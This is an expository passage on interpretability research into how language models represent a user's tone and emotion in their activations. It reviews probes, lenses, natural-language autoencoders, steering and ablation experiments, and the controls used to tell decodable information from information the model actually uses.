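To see what can go wrong without such a correction, suppose activations have only two entries. Friendly prompts average $(3,4)$ and hostile ones $(1,0)$, so the raw direction is $d=(2,4)$ and the midpoint is $(2,2)$. The friendly average scores $+10$ and the hostile average $-10$.

Now suppose that neutral text varies along the second axis, and that this axis tracks length. The friendly prompts in our collection happened to be longer than the hostile ones, and the difference of means has mixed the two properties together. Someone then writes a long, hostile prompt, whose activation is $(1,6)$. Measured from the midpoint, it is $(-1,4)$, and its score is

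$$(2,4)\cdot(-1,4)=-2+16=+14 .$$

The probe rates it as friendlier than the average friendly prompt. If we remove the length axis from the direction, we are left with $(2,0)$, and the score becomes

$$(2,0)\cdot(-1,4)=-2 ,$$

which is exactly the score that the average hostile prompt gets on the corrected direction.

The quality of the correction depends on the neutral text. In the example, the neutral prompts varied only in length. Real transcripts also differ in topic, format and formality, and removing their main components removes any part of the tone direction that overlaps with these. If friendly users do write more casually, a probe for friendliness may lose some real signal along with the confound. Even in the example, the correction reduces the distance between the two group averages, measured along the direction, from about 4.5 to 2.

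Another method reduces the weight of the length axis without removing it. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the matrix that describes how activations vary within each group:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}d .$$

If the variance within each group is 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second, with no correlation between them, then $w=(2,\,0.25)$. The long hostile prompt now scores $-2+1=-1$, which is on the correct side of the boundary but close to it. This works only if the labelled texts vary in length within each tone. If every friendly example were long and every hostile one short, discriminant analysis and logistic regression would both use length as strong evidence of friendliness.

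Held-out prompts from the same collection would not reveal that the probe had learned length instead of tone, because friendly prompts would be longer there too. The probe would fail only on a collection in which friendly prompts are not longer, so researchers who suspect a particular confound need to write prompts in which it varies independently of tone.

### Which layer and which position

Many studies read the activation at the last token, because only that activation can draw on the whole text. Zhang and Zhong did this in two small chat models, training separate probes at five depths. With seven equally frequent classes, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

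| Depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (embedding) | 14% | 14% |
| 25% | 64% | 74% |
| 50% | 72% | 78% |
| 75% | 80% | 77% |
| 100% (last layer) | 79% | 77% |

At depth 0 the probe receives only the embedding of the last token, which the chat template makes the same for every text, so it performs at chance. After a quarter of the layers, attention has brought enough information to the last token for the probe to classify most texts correctly. Accuracy peaks before the final layer, which Zhang and Zhong attribute to that layer's role in predicting the next token. The drop is only about one percentage point, so the final-layer vector still contains nearly as much information about the emotion as any earlier one.

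Their probe was a small two-layer neural network, which can pick up patterns that do not lie along a single direction. The table therefore shows that the emotion can be recovered, but not that it has a direction. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for directions. It compares twelve kinds of classifier on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, linear classifiers distinguished positive from negative film reviews with about 90% accuracy, about as well as the best non-linear ones.

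Di Palma and colleagues also compared the last token with five ways of combining, or pooling, the activations at all positions: the mean, the maximum, the minimum, a weighted mean, and the first three joined into one vector. For each dataset they report the best combinations of layer, classifier and pooling method. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the last token was slightly worse on one set of film reviews (91.8% against 92.0%, or about two reviews out of 1,066) and much worse on a dataset of short texts with six emotion labels (69% against 87%, or 360 texts out of 2,000). The gap on the film reviews isn't meaningful, because the best result was chosen from hundreds of combinations.

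That result of 87% came from layer 0, the earliest layer they tested. Each token's vector has been through one layer at most by then and still mainly reflects which word it belongs to. Joining the mean, maximum and minimum of these vectors is a little like counting the words in the text, and a classifier can tell a sad text from an angry one quite well by its vocabulary. So pooling can work best in early layers, even where the last token alone is useless for detecting emotion, as in Zhang and Zhong's table. Despite its lower accuracy, the last token is more informative about what the model does next, because its activation can reflect the user's mood only if the network has brought that information there.

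Wrapping the texts in the chat template also raised accuracy at the last layer in Zhang and Zhong's tests, from 77% to 81% for Qwen3-8B and from 74% to 77% for LLaMA 3.1-8B. Without a template, the last token is whatever the user typed last, which may be a full stop in one text and a swear word in another.

A direction can also be computed from activations at one kind of token position and used at another. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over the later tokens of stories, then took readings at a single colon in a conversation. This isn't guaranteed to work, so they tested it on twelve prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, and the readings along the matching direction were as expected.

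Zhang and Zhong trained another probe to identify the emotion of the user's original message from activations at random points in the models' replies. It could still do so hundreds of tokens into a reply, and for longer with anger and fear than with joy and surprise. The reply itself reveals the user's emotion, however, which weakens this as evidence of a lasting internal trace. If the model has just written that it is sorry to hear about someone's loss, a probe can identify sadness from the reply alone.

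### Reading activations through the vocabulary

A probe finds only the properties for which someone has prepared labels. Other methods ask which words an activation is associated with, and need no labels for tone. The oldest of these is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's last step to an earlier layer, as if all the layers in between did not exist:

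$$\operatorname{logit\ lens}(h^{(\ell)})=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

If "frustrated" and "sorry" are near the top of the resulting distribution at the last prompt token, a researcher may conclude that the model has detected the user's irritation. Applying the same matrix to a direction shows which tokens that direction directly favours. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their emotion vectors. The "sad" vector raised the logits of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector raised those of "urgent" and "bankrupt". Other entries in their list make less sense. For example, "postpon" is among the tokens that the "angry" vector lowers most.

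The logit lens relies on a direction having the same meaning in layer 10 as in the final layer. This is reasonable for the last few layers, but in earlier layers the output is often noise. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a linear map for each layer, trained to make that layer's output match the model's final prediction. But the map learns to predict the final output from whatever correlates with it, so the lens may show the final word early and miss the intermediate steps.

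In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published a lens that addresses both problems. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation affects the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. The effect is described by a Jacobian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of numbers in the earlier and later vectors. They averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

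$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \operatorname{J\text{-}lens}(h)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. To see the difference, suppose irritation lies along the first of two axes in some middle layer, and the row for "sorry" in the unembedding is $(0,1)$. For an irritated prompt with activation $(1,0)$, the logit lens gives "sorry" a score of 0. Now suppose the later layers keep the first entry and on average add half of it to the second. Then $J_\ell h=(1,\,0.5)$, and "sorry" scores 0.5. (The example leaves out normalisation.) Because the average includes later positions, a high score means the activation tends to make a word more likely at some point in the text, not necessarily as the next token.

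Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words they read from the activations influence the model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping directions this way produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

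The lens covers a small part of what an activation contains. An activation typically has no more than about 25 of these word directions strongly active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance. The team also built concept vectors in much the same way as a tone probe, by recording the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about" some concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector lay in the part that the lens can read. But when the model had to name a concept it had chosen, swapping that small part for another concept's brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

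If tone directions divide similarly, a probe may get most of its signal from a part of the activation that has little to do with whether the model can name the tone. Another experiment supports this possibility. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 short passages with a particular tense, dialect, register (level of formality) or grammatical structure. Before each passage, they asked it either to predict the next word or to name the property. For a passage set in the past, "past" appeared in the lens when the question was about time, but never when the task was to predict the next word. The predicted word had the right tense in both cases. So the model may have registered formality or anger even when "formal" or "angry" is absent from the lens.

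The presence of a word in the lens can also mislead. For eight passages in various languages, the lens showed the name of the language at similar rates whatever the task. In one Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. By analogy, a model could continue in a user's formal style without using the direction for "formal", even if the lens displays that word.

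The method's output is noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it becomes a prediction of the next token. Each direction stands for a single token, so a description such as "passive-aggressive" may have no direction of its own. The team found the plain logit lens quite useful, though somewhat less reliable than this method, mostly in earlier layers.

### When a probe finds what the readout cannot express

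All of these lenses end with the unembedding matrix, which the model learns during training like its other weights. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the layers below can learn something before the matrix learns to read it out. The study used saved versions of the Pythia models from different stages of training. One task was to complete phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". To choose correctly, the model has to represent the subject as plural, even though the nearest noun is singular.

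By the log-odds formula, the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when $u\cdot(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}})$ is positive, where $u$ is the normalised final-layer vector. A probe on $u$ can use any direction. Suppose plural subjects give $u=(0,1)$ and singular ones give $u=(0,-1)$, while $w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$ is still $(1,0)$. The product is zero in both cases, so the model gives the two verbs equal probability, but a probe that reads the second entry always identifies the subject's number correctly. If training then moves $w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$ towards $(1,1)$, the model starts to favour the correct verb, even though the final-layer vectors have not changed.

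He and colleagues found such a gap in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the way through training. A logistic regression probe identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between the two verbs was at chance. They also applied the unembedding matrices from other stages of training, except the final one, to the same vectors, and even the best did no better than chance. Probes trained on the prompt tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so the first probe's success did not come from surface features of the prompts or from overfitting.

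A change in a logit during training can come from either side, as He and colleagues write out for two stages that differ by $\Delta u$ and $\Delta w_t$:

$$\Delta z_t=\Delta u\cdot w_t+u\cdot\Delta w_t+\Delta u\cdot\Delta w_t .$$

They found that the unembedding of the Pythia models reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Around the same time, its rows come to reflect word categories such as nouns for animals. On ordinary text, the step-1,000 unembedding predicted much better from the step-256 vectors than the step-256 unembedding did, with a loss 1.50 nats lower (nats are the unit of the training loss). To test whether the early gap between a probe and the model's output depends on how fast the unembedding learns, they varied that speed in small models of 31 million parameters. The gap was larger when the unembedding learned more slowly, but the models ended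 up with almost the same final loss.

The lag occurs early in training. On several tasks, the model's output later caught up with the probe, and the learning-speed experiment used one very small model size with a single run per setting. A finished chat model is long past this stage, at least for grammatical number. But the study does separate two easily confused measurements: a probe measures whether information is available in a vector, and the logits measure whether the model's readout expresses it in a particular choice of words. Accurate probes for the user's tone show that the information is available, but, as in the three-token example, they don't show whether the next-token distribution depends on it.

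### Translating activations into sentences

A list of single tokens often leaves the researcher to guess how they belong together. "Angry" at the top of the list might refer to the user, to someone in the user's story, or to the topic of an article. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error $\mathcal{L}$, and the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

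$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $z$ is the description, $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the mean activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Readability comes mainly from a preparatory stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets and both parts learned to match these summaries with activations. Opus was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this brings unknown biases into the descriptions. The preparatory stage also teaches the verbalizer from the start what a plausible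 description looks like.

The descriptions include traits of the user that the context only implies, such as gender or occupation. The most detailed case concerns the user's native language. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

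No labelled dataset of "users who seem secretly Russian" existed, so a probe would not have found this unless someone had already thought to look for it. The main advantage of a method that needs no labels is that it avoids this limitation. It could also find a tone that nobody had thought to list, such as forced cheerfulness.

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first measured the descriptions' accuracy on five tasks in which they could tell what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores are useful for comparing autoencoders but do not show that activations provide any information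 beyond the text.

In a second test, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted claims about the input text and checked them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, the verbalizer's output for a passage on Korean history included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, though the text was about historical records of that kind. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and did not fall with training.

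The researchers also checked whether the two parts had learned to give certain phrases a private meaning that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

Finally, they changed the model's behaviour by editing descriptions. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the activation at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the couplet usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. So the descriptions have some connection to what the model writes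 next, but editing them controls it only roughly.

"The user is frustrated" would count as a thematic claim, the more reliable type, and one could look for it at several neighbouring tokens. But the accuracy figures apply to claims about the input text, which can be checked against it. A claim about how the model interprets the user's frustration can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is also a large language model and may draw its own conclusions. If an activation encodes only that the text is a complaint about wasted time, the verbalizer can infer that the writer is frustrated and report it, whether or not the original model made that inference. A linear probe is less able to do this because it computes a single weighted sum.

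An autoencoder also takes far more compute than a tone probe. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on sixteen high-end GPUs, not counting the preparatory stage. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position is impractical in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. A tone probe needs only one dot product per activation and can run on every token of a conversation.

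## The view that the model represents the prompt's tone and uses it

The most natural reading of a high tone score is that the model represents the prompt's tone and uses it. Sofroniew and colleagues give a reason why training would produce such a representation. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and what people write depends on how they feel. A frustrated customer words an answer differently from a satisfied one, so a network that infers the writer's mood can better predict the next words.

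Readings alone can support only the first part of this view, that the activations follow a text's mood and not just its vocabulary. To show that the output depends on this representation, researchers have to change the activations, either by adding a direction (steering) or by removing one (ablation).

### The sentiment neuron and the sentiment direction

Both kinds of evidence are older than chat models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was recurrent, an older design than the transformer, and was given no information about which reviews were positive. It carried a single vector of 4,096 numbers from one byte to the next. When the researchers trained a logistic regression on this vector, they noticed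 that one of the numbers corresponded directly to sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. A simple threshold on that number classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 numbers.

They then held the number at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The positive setting produced praise for a hammock, and the negative one produced complaints about broken and ill-fitting products. The setting didn't fully control the tone, since some of the negative reviews also contained praise.

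Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% to suggest that the network kept almost all its information about sentiment in this one number. But the other units may have duplicated that information, which would not raise the accuracy. A later experiment supports this. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2019 experiment in which Donnelly and Roegiest disabled the sentiment neuron, with little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The network did respond, however, when researchers set the neuron's value.

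A transformer's residual stream usually represents a property as a direction that involves many of the vector's entries. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the activations at the adjective. They computed a direction in five ways, including a difference of means and logistic regression. In the first layer of GPT-2-small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and close to zero with a random direction, so the methods had found much the same direction.

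The direction also responded to negation. In "You never fail", the reading at "fail" started negative and became positive after several layers. With one of the five methods, the reading reversed between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of 27 such examples.

To test whether the model used the direction, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8B classify real film reviews, then kept the correctly classified reviews that contained at least one comma. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy on these reviews from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance.

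Removing the direction only at the commas caused an 18-point drop, although a comma expresses no sentiment of its own. The model had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words at the comma and used it from there at later positions. Full stops played a similar role in short stories about characters who love or hate parties, where the model predicted whether a character would feel excited or nervous. With no filler text, altering the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect on the prediction as altering the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of filler, the ratio rose to 1.15. It is hard to see why a network would build and use such summaries if its output did not depend on them.

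However, the method behind the 38-point drop made a large effect more likely. That method, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative prompt changes the model's answer most. A tone probe usually comes from a difference of means or a logistic regression, neither of which uses the model's output. In another test on film reviews, with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, swapping values in one layer reversed 53.5% of answers along the searched direction, 17.4% along the difference-of-means direction and 0.6% along a random direction. The difference-of-means direction therefore affected the output, but much less than the direction selected for its effect.

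### Readings that follow meaning

Zhang and Zhong's probes recovered emotion at the last prompt token, but they could have relied mostly on emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues designed several tests to separate vocabulary from meaning in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stories they used to compute the 171 emotion directions already helped, because the writing instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. A story for "afraid" had to convey fear through the character's behaviour, thoughts and surroundings.

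The twelve test prompts didn't name the target emotion either. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years and the user doesn't know what to do with its things. In another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the phone is almost dead. At the colon after "Assistant", the "sad" direction responded to the prompt about the dog and the "afraid" direction to the one about the break-in. The "loving" direction responded to all twelve prompts, including the break-in. Its reading had also risen at the colon in all eight prompts with mismatched emotions.

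Another series of prompts changed only the amount of Tylenol a user reports having taken for back pain. Tylenol is a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, and the readings varied with the dose. In a more detailed version, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no systematic difference in the "terrified" reading. In later layers, the reading was higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference peaked at the colon.

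The user sounds equally delighted in both versions of that prompt, so the "terrified" reading reflects the danger of the situation, not the tone of the message. This is impressive evidence that the direction follows meaning, but it makes such directions harder to use as tone probes, because a high fear score may come from a cheerful user who has overlooked a danger.

Negation worked much as in the GPT-2 experiment. At the emotion word, the readings for "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion were similar in early layers, but in later layers the reading for the negated version dropped almost to zero. The team also tested whether context carries over into identical text. In two versions of a prompt, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the shared part, the two versions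 hardly differed in early layers, but the "happy" reading still differed in late layers, with a very large difference at the colon.

Another 16 prompts each described two people with different emotions and then mentioned both again. At a later "her", the early layers showed little of that person's emotion. In deeper layers, the reading for her emotion rose, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. Counting emotional words could not produce this difference, because both emotions occur in the text.

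The arrangement of the 171 directions is weaker evidence. The axis along which they vary most separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlates with human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81 over 45 emotions). But Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple word-embedding model might produce a similar arrangement. The results from the dose and marriage prompts are harder to explain that way, since almost all the words are the same and only the interpretation changes.

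In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a direction using far less material. Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, eight emotions and a neutral one, averaged the final-token activations for each category, and took the axis along which the nine averages varied most. Although Radwan used no positive or negative labels to find it, this axis distinguished positive from negative film reviews in SST-2, a standard test set, with an AUROC of 0.772 in Llama-3-8B. A probe trained on 6,920 labelled reviews reached 0.828. When Radwan used the nine category names instead of passages, the resulting axis did no better than guessing, so the original axis depends on how the model processes descriptions of emotional situations.

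The best layer for reading the axis depended on the model. Radwan read it two-thirds of the way through Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the reading was at chance halfway through and best near the end, at 0.787. A researcher who looked only at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3-8B has no such axis.

### Steering the model's preferences

All of these readings could come from a representation that the rest of the network ignores. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering the model's choices between activities. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They then asked the model which of two activities, labeled A and B, it would prefer. They pre-filled the opening bracket of the answer so that the next token would be the letter, and recorded which letter had the higher logit. Presenting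 every pair in both orders gave 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons.

They used the results to compute an Elo score for each activity, the rating chess players get from wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and the fraud scored 583.

In a separate prompt, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured activation along the emotion directions at the tokens describing it. Elo scores tended to rise with the "blissful" reading (r = 0.71) and fall with the "hostile" reading (r = −0.74). So far this is only a correlation, and it would appear even if the model judged activities by some other feature that accompanies pleasantness.

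They then divided the activities into two groups of 32. For one group, they added an emotion direction to the activations at each activity's tokens, across the same middle layers, and they left the other group unchanged. They repeated all the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise win half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

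The team repeated this with 35 emotion directions. Those whose readings had correlated more strongly with preference also shifted preference more when used for steering, and with the same sign (r = 0.85). This is the study's best evidence that the directions affect the output. General damage to the activations could not explain the result, because changes of the same size raised preference with some emotions and lowered it with others.

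However, the 35 directions share a strong pleasant–unpleasant axis, so they are not 35 independent tests. If only that axis influenced the choice, all the directions would still line up in this way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses pleasantness than that it uses "blissful" as distinct from "cheerful".

The added vector was also large, half as long as a typical activation at each of the layers involved. Steering this strongly shows how the network responds when a direction is far more active than usual, and the ordinary variation between two prompts may have much less influence. But Sofroniew and colleagues found effects on behaviour with "desperate" and "calm" vectors a tenth as long, so the influence isn't confined to extreme changes.

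### Information that the model does not use

A sceptic would reply that a property can be decodable without being used, like the third entry in the three-token example. Similarly, a real network may compute the user's anger in any layer because doing so helps predict some texts, and then not use it for the current reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, therefore treats successful decoding as a correlational finding that does not show whether the model depends on the information.

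There is an even simpler worry, that the probe has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes that identify parts of speech. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, relabels the whole dataset accordingly and trains the same kind of probe on it. The language model cannot have represented these labels, because the researcher made them up. A probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the method to part-of-speech tagging, defines selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

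$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a large probe for part of speech scores 92% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, while a linear probe scores 90% and 60%. The linear probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 30 points, compared with 7 for the large probe. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence about the model, even though it is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on this task.

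*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, and how well a probe memorises may be weak evidence of how it solves the real task.

A control for a tone probe would have to account for whatever the probe might rely on instead of tone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning would help it recover the right answer elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position,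 and the real probes still beat it in all 50 cases. Shuffling tone labels among prompts of equal length would similarly show whether a tone probe had learned to measure length instead.

Other properties may vary together with tone in ways that are harder to control. Angry messages contain more swear words, for example, and a probe may recognise the words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by running the probe in reverse. Their encoding probe is a regression that predicts the activation from a list of known properties of the text. They measure the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained (UV), then leave out one property and fit the regression again. Applied to tone, the calculation would be

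$$\text{contribution of tone}=\mathrm{UV}(\text{all properties except tone})-\mathrm{UV}(\text{all properties}).$$

If the list already includes vocabulary and length, and leaving out tone makes no difference, the activation contains no trace of tone beyond what the other properties explain. An ordinary probe could still predict tone accurately from the same activations. The method also measures different properties on the same scale. In a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but those figures don't show which of the two affects the activations more.

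Shen and colleagues tested the method on speech models and on BERT, an older text model, and found that syntax and vocabulary each made a separate contribution to the activations. They did not test emotion. They also point out that the encoding probe is observational, so it can show that tone makes a separate contribution to the activation, but only an intervention can show whether the model's output depends on that contribution.

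In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues proposed such an intervention, which is to make the model forget the property and see what changes. One way to do this is to train a linear classifier for the property and remove its direction $w$ (scaled to length one) from every activation:

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w .$$

A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the step until classifiers do no better than chance. The modified activations then go through the rest of the model. Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech and other linguistic properties from BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. Removing the properties that were easy to decode did not necessarily harm the predictions most.

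*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same mismatch in activations from just before a model answers "True" or "False", a position where tone probes are often read. The researchers broke these activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few out of many learned directions. They ranked the features by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the choice between the two answers was to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high in both reversed the model's answer much more often than removing features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's verdict but not the model's behaviour. The experiment did not involve tone, but a tone direction could also mix features that the model uses with features that only help the probe.

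### Removing emotion directions from Qwen2.5

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used probes on emotion directions and also removed those same directions. They studied two small open chat models, the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and computed directions for eight emotions from 7,417 human-labelled comments. They took the directions from one middle layer in each model and chose that layer without looking at sentiment labels. They then tested how much the eight directions contribute when the model labels a tweet from the TweetEval collection or an SST-2 film review as positive or negative.

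The directions did well as probes. A logistic regression given only a tweet's eight emotion scores was right 88.66% of the time for the smaller model and 90.70% for the larger. With the whole activation, the figures were 91.70% and 93.46%.

Removing the directions from the activations at the tweet's tokens lowered the models' own accuracy by 9.33 and 9.67 points. The eight directions span seven dimensions, because each is defined relative to the others. Removing seven random dimensions instead lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

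That comparison favours the emotion directions because it does not equalise the size of the change. Activations are spread very unevenly across directions. A random seven-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space holds on average 7/2,048, or 0.34%, of an activation's squared length, while the emotion directions in the larger model held 8.10%. By this measure, removing the emotion directions changed the activations more than twenty times as much as removing random ones, and a larger change may do more harm whatever it removes.

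Khan and colleagues therefore matched the energy of the two changes. They removed only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotional component, and chose it for each text so that the change was as large as in the random removal. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion directions, the changed activation and the energy of the change are

$$h'=h-\beta\,QQ^\top h,\qquad E=\beta^2\,\frac{\lVert QQ^\top h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

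With matched energy, removing emotion lowered performance by 2.39 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger. These figures, which make the directions look unimportant, come from a very partial removal. For the larger model, $\beta^2\times 8.10\%$ has to equal 0.35%, the average energy of the random changes, so $\beta$ is about 0.2. For the smaller model it is about 0.4. If a hostile tweet scored −10 along some direction in the larger model and a friendly one +10, they would still score about −8 and +8 after the removal.

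The matched test compares the model's sensitivity to equally large changes along emotional and random directions. It can't show how well the model would perform without the emotional component. Removing that component entirely does test this, but the experiment has no control of comparable size. A fairer comparison would remove directions that hold as much of the activation as the emotional ones but encode something else, such as topic. Khan and colleagues list such controls as future work.

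The statistical evidence is also thin. Each matched test used 600 texts, and the team had already inspected the tweets earlier in the project. They made eight comparisons and used the Holm adjustment to correct for the increased chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The two effects on tweets remained significant after this correction (p = 0.002 and 0.04), although a stricter set of confidence intervals included zero for the larger model. On SST-2, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant.

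Part of the damage seems to have had little to do with emotion. In both models, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts at the chosen layer. Khan and colleagues repeated the full removal after clearing this shared variation from the emotion directions, as the Anthropic team had done with theirs. On film reviews, the larger model's loss shrank from 4.17 points to 0.33. On tweets, it fell only from 9.67 to 7.00, so the emotional content seems to have mattered there.

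The cleaned directions also worked better for steering. In the larger model, adding the direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, at 5% of the activation's length, raised the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" for a tweet by 1.21 on average, which more than triples the odds. The strongest of 50 random directions raised the log-odds by 0.59, and the uncleaned emotional direction raised them by 0.28.

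### Small effects and spare copies

A small loss after removal may mean that the model doesn't use the information or that it has another copy. The Qwen2.5 models had plenty of copies. The emotion directions covered less than 60% of the direction that best separates positive from negative tweets by their averages (less than 67% after cleaning). Even seven random dimensions let a probe rank tweets by sentiment with an AUROC of about 0.75. Khan and colleagues changed the activations at only one layer, and only at the tokens of the text itself. By that layer, attention may already have carried the sentiment to later tokens, such as the last prompt token, where the removal didn't reach it.

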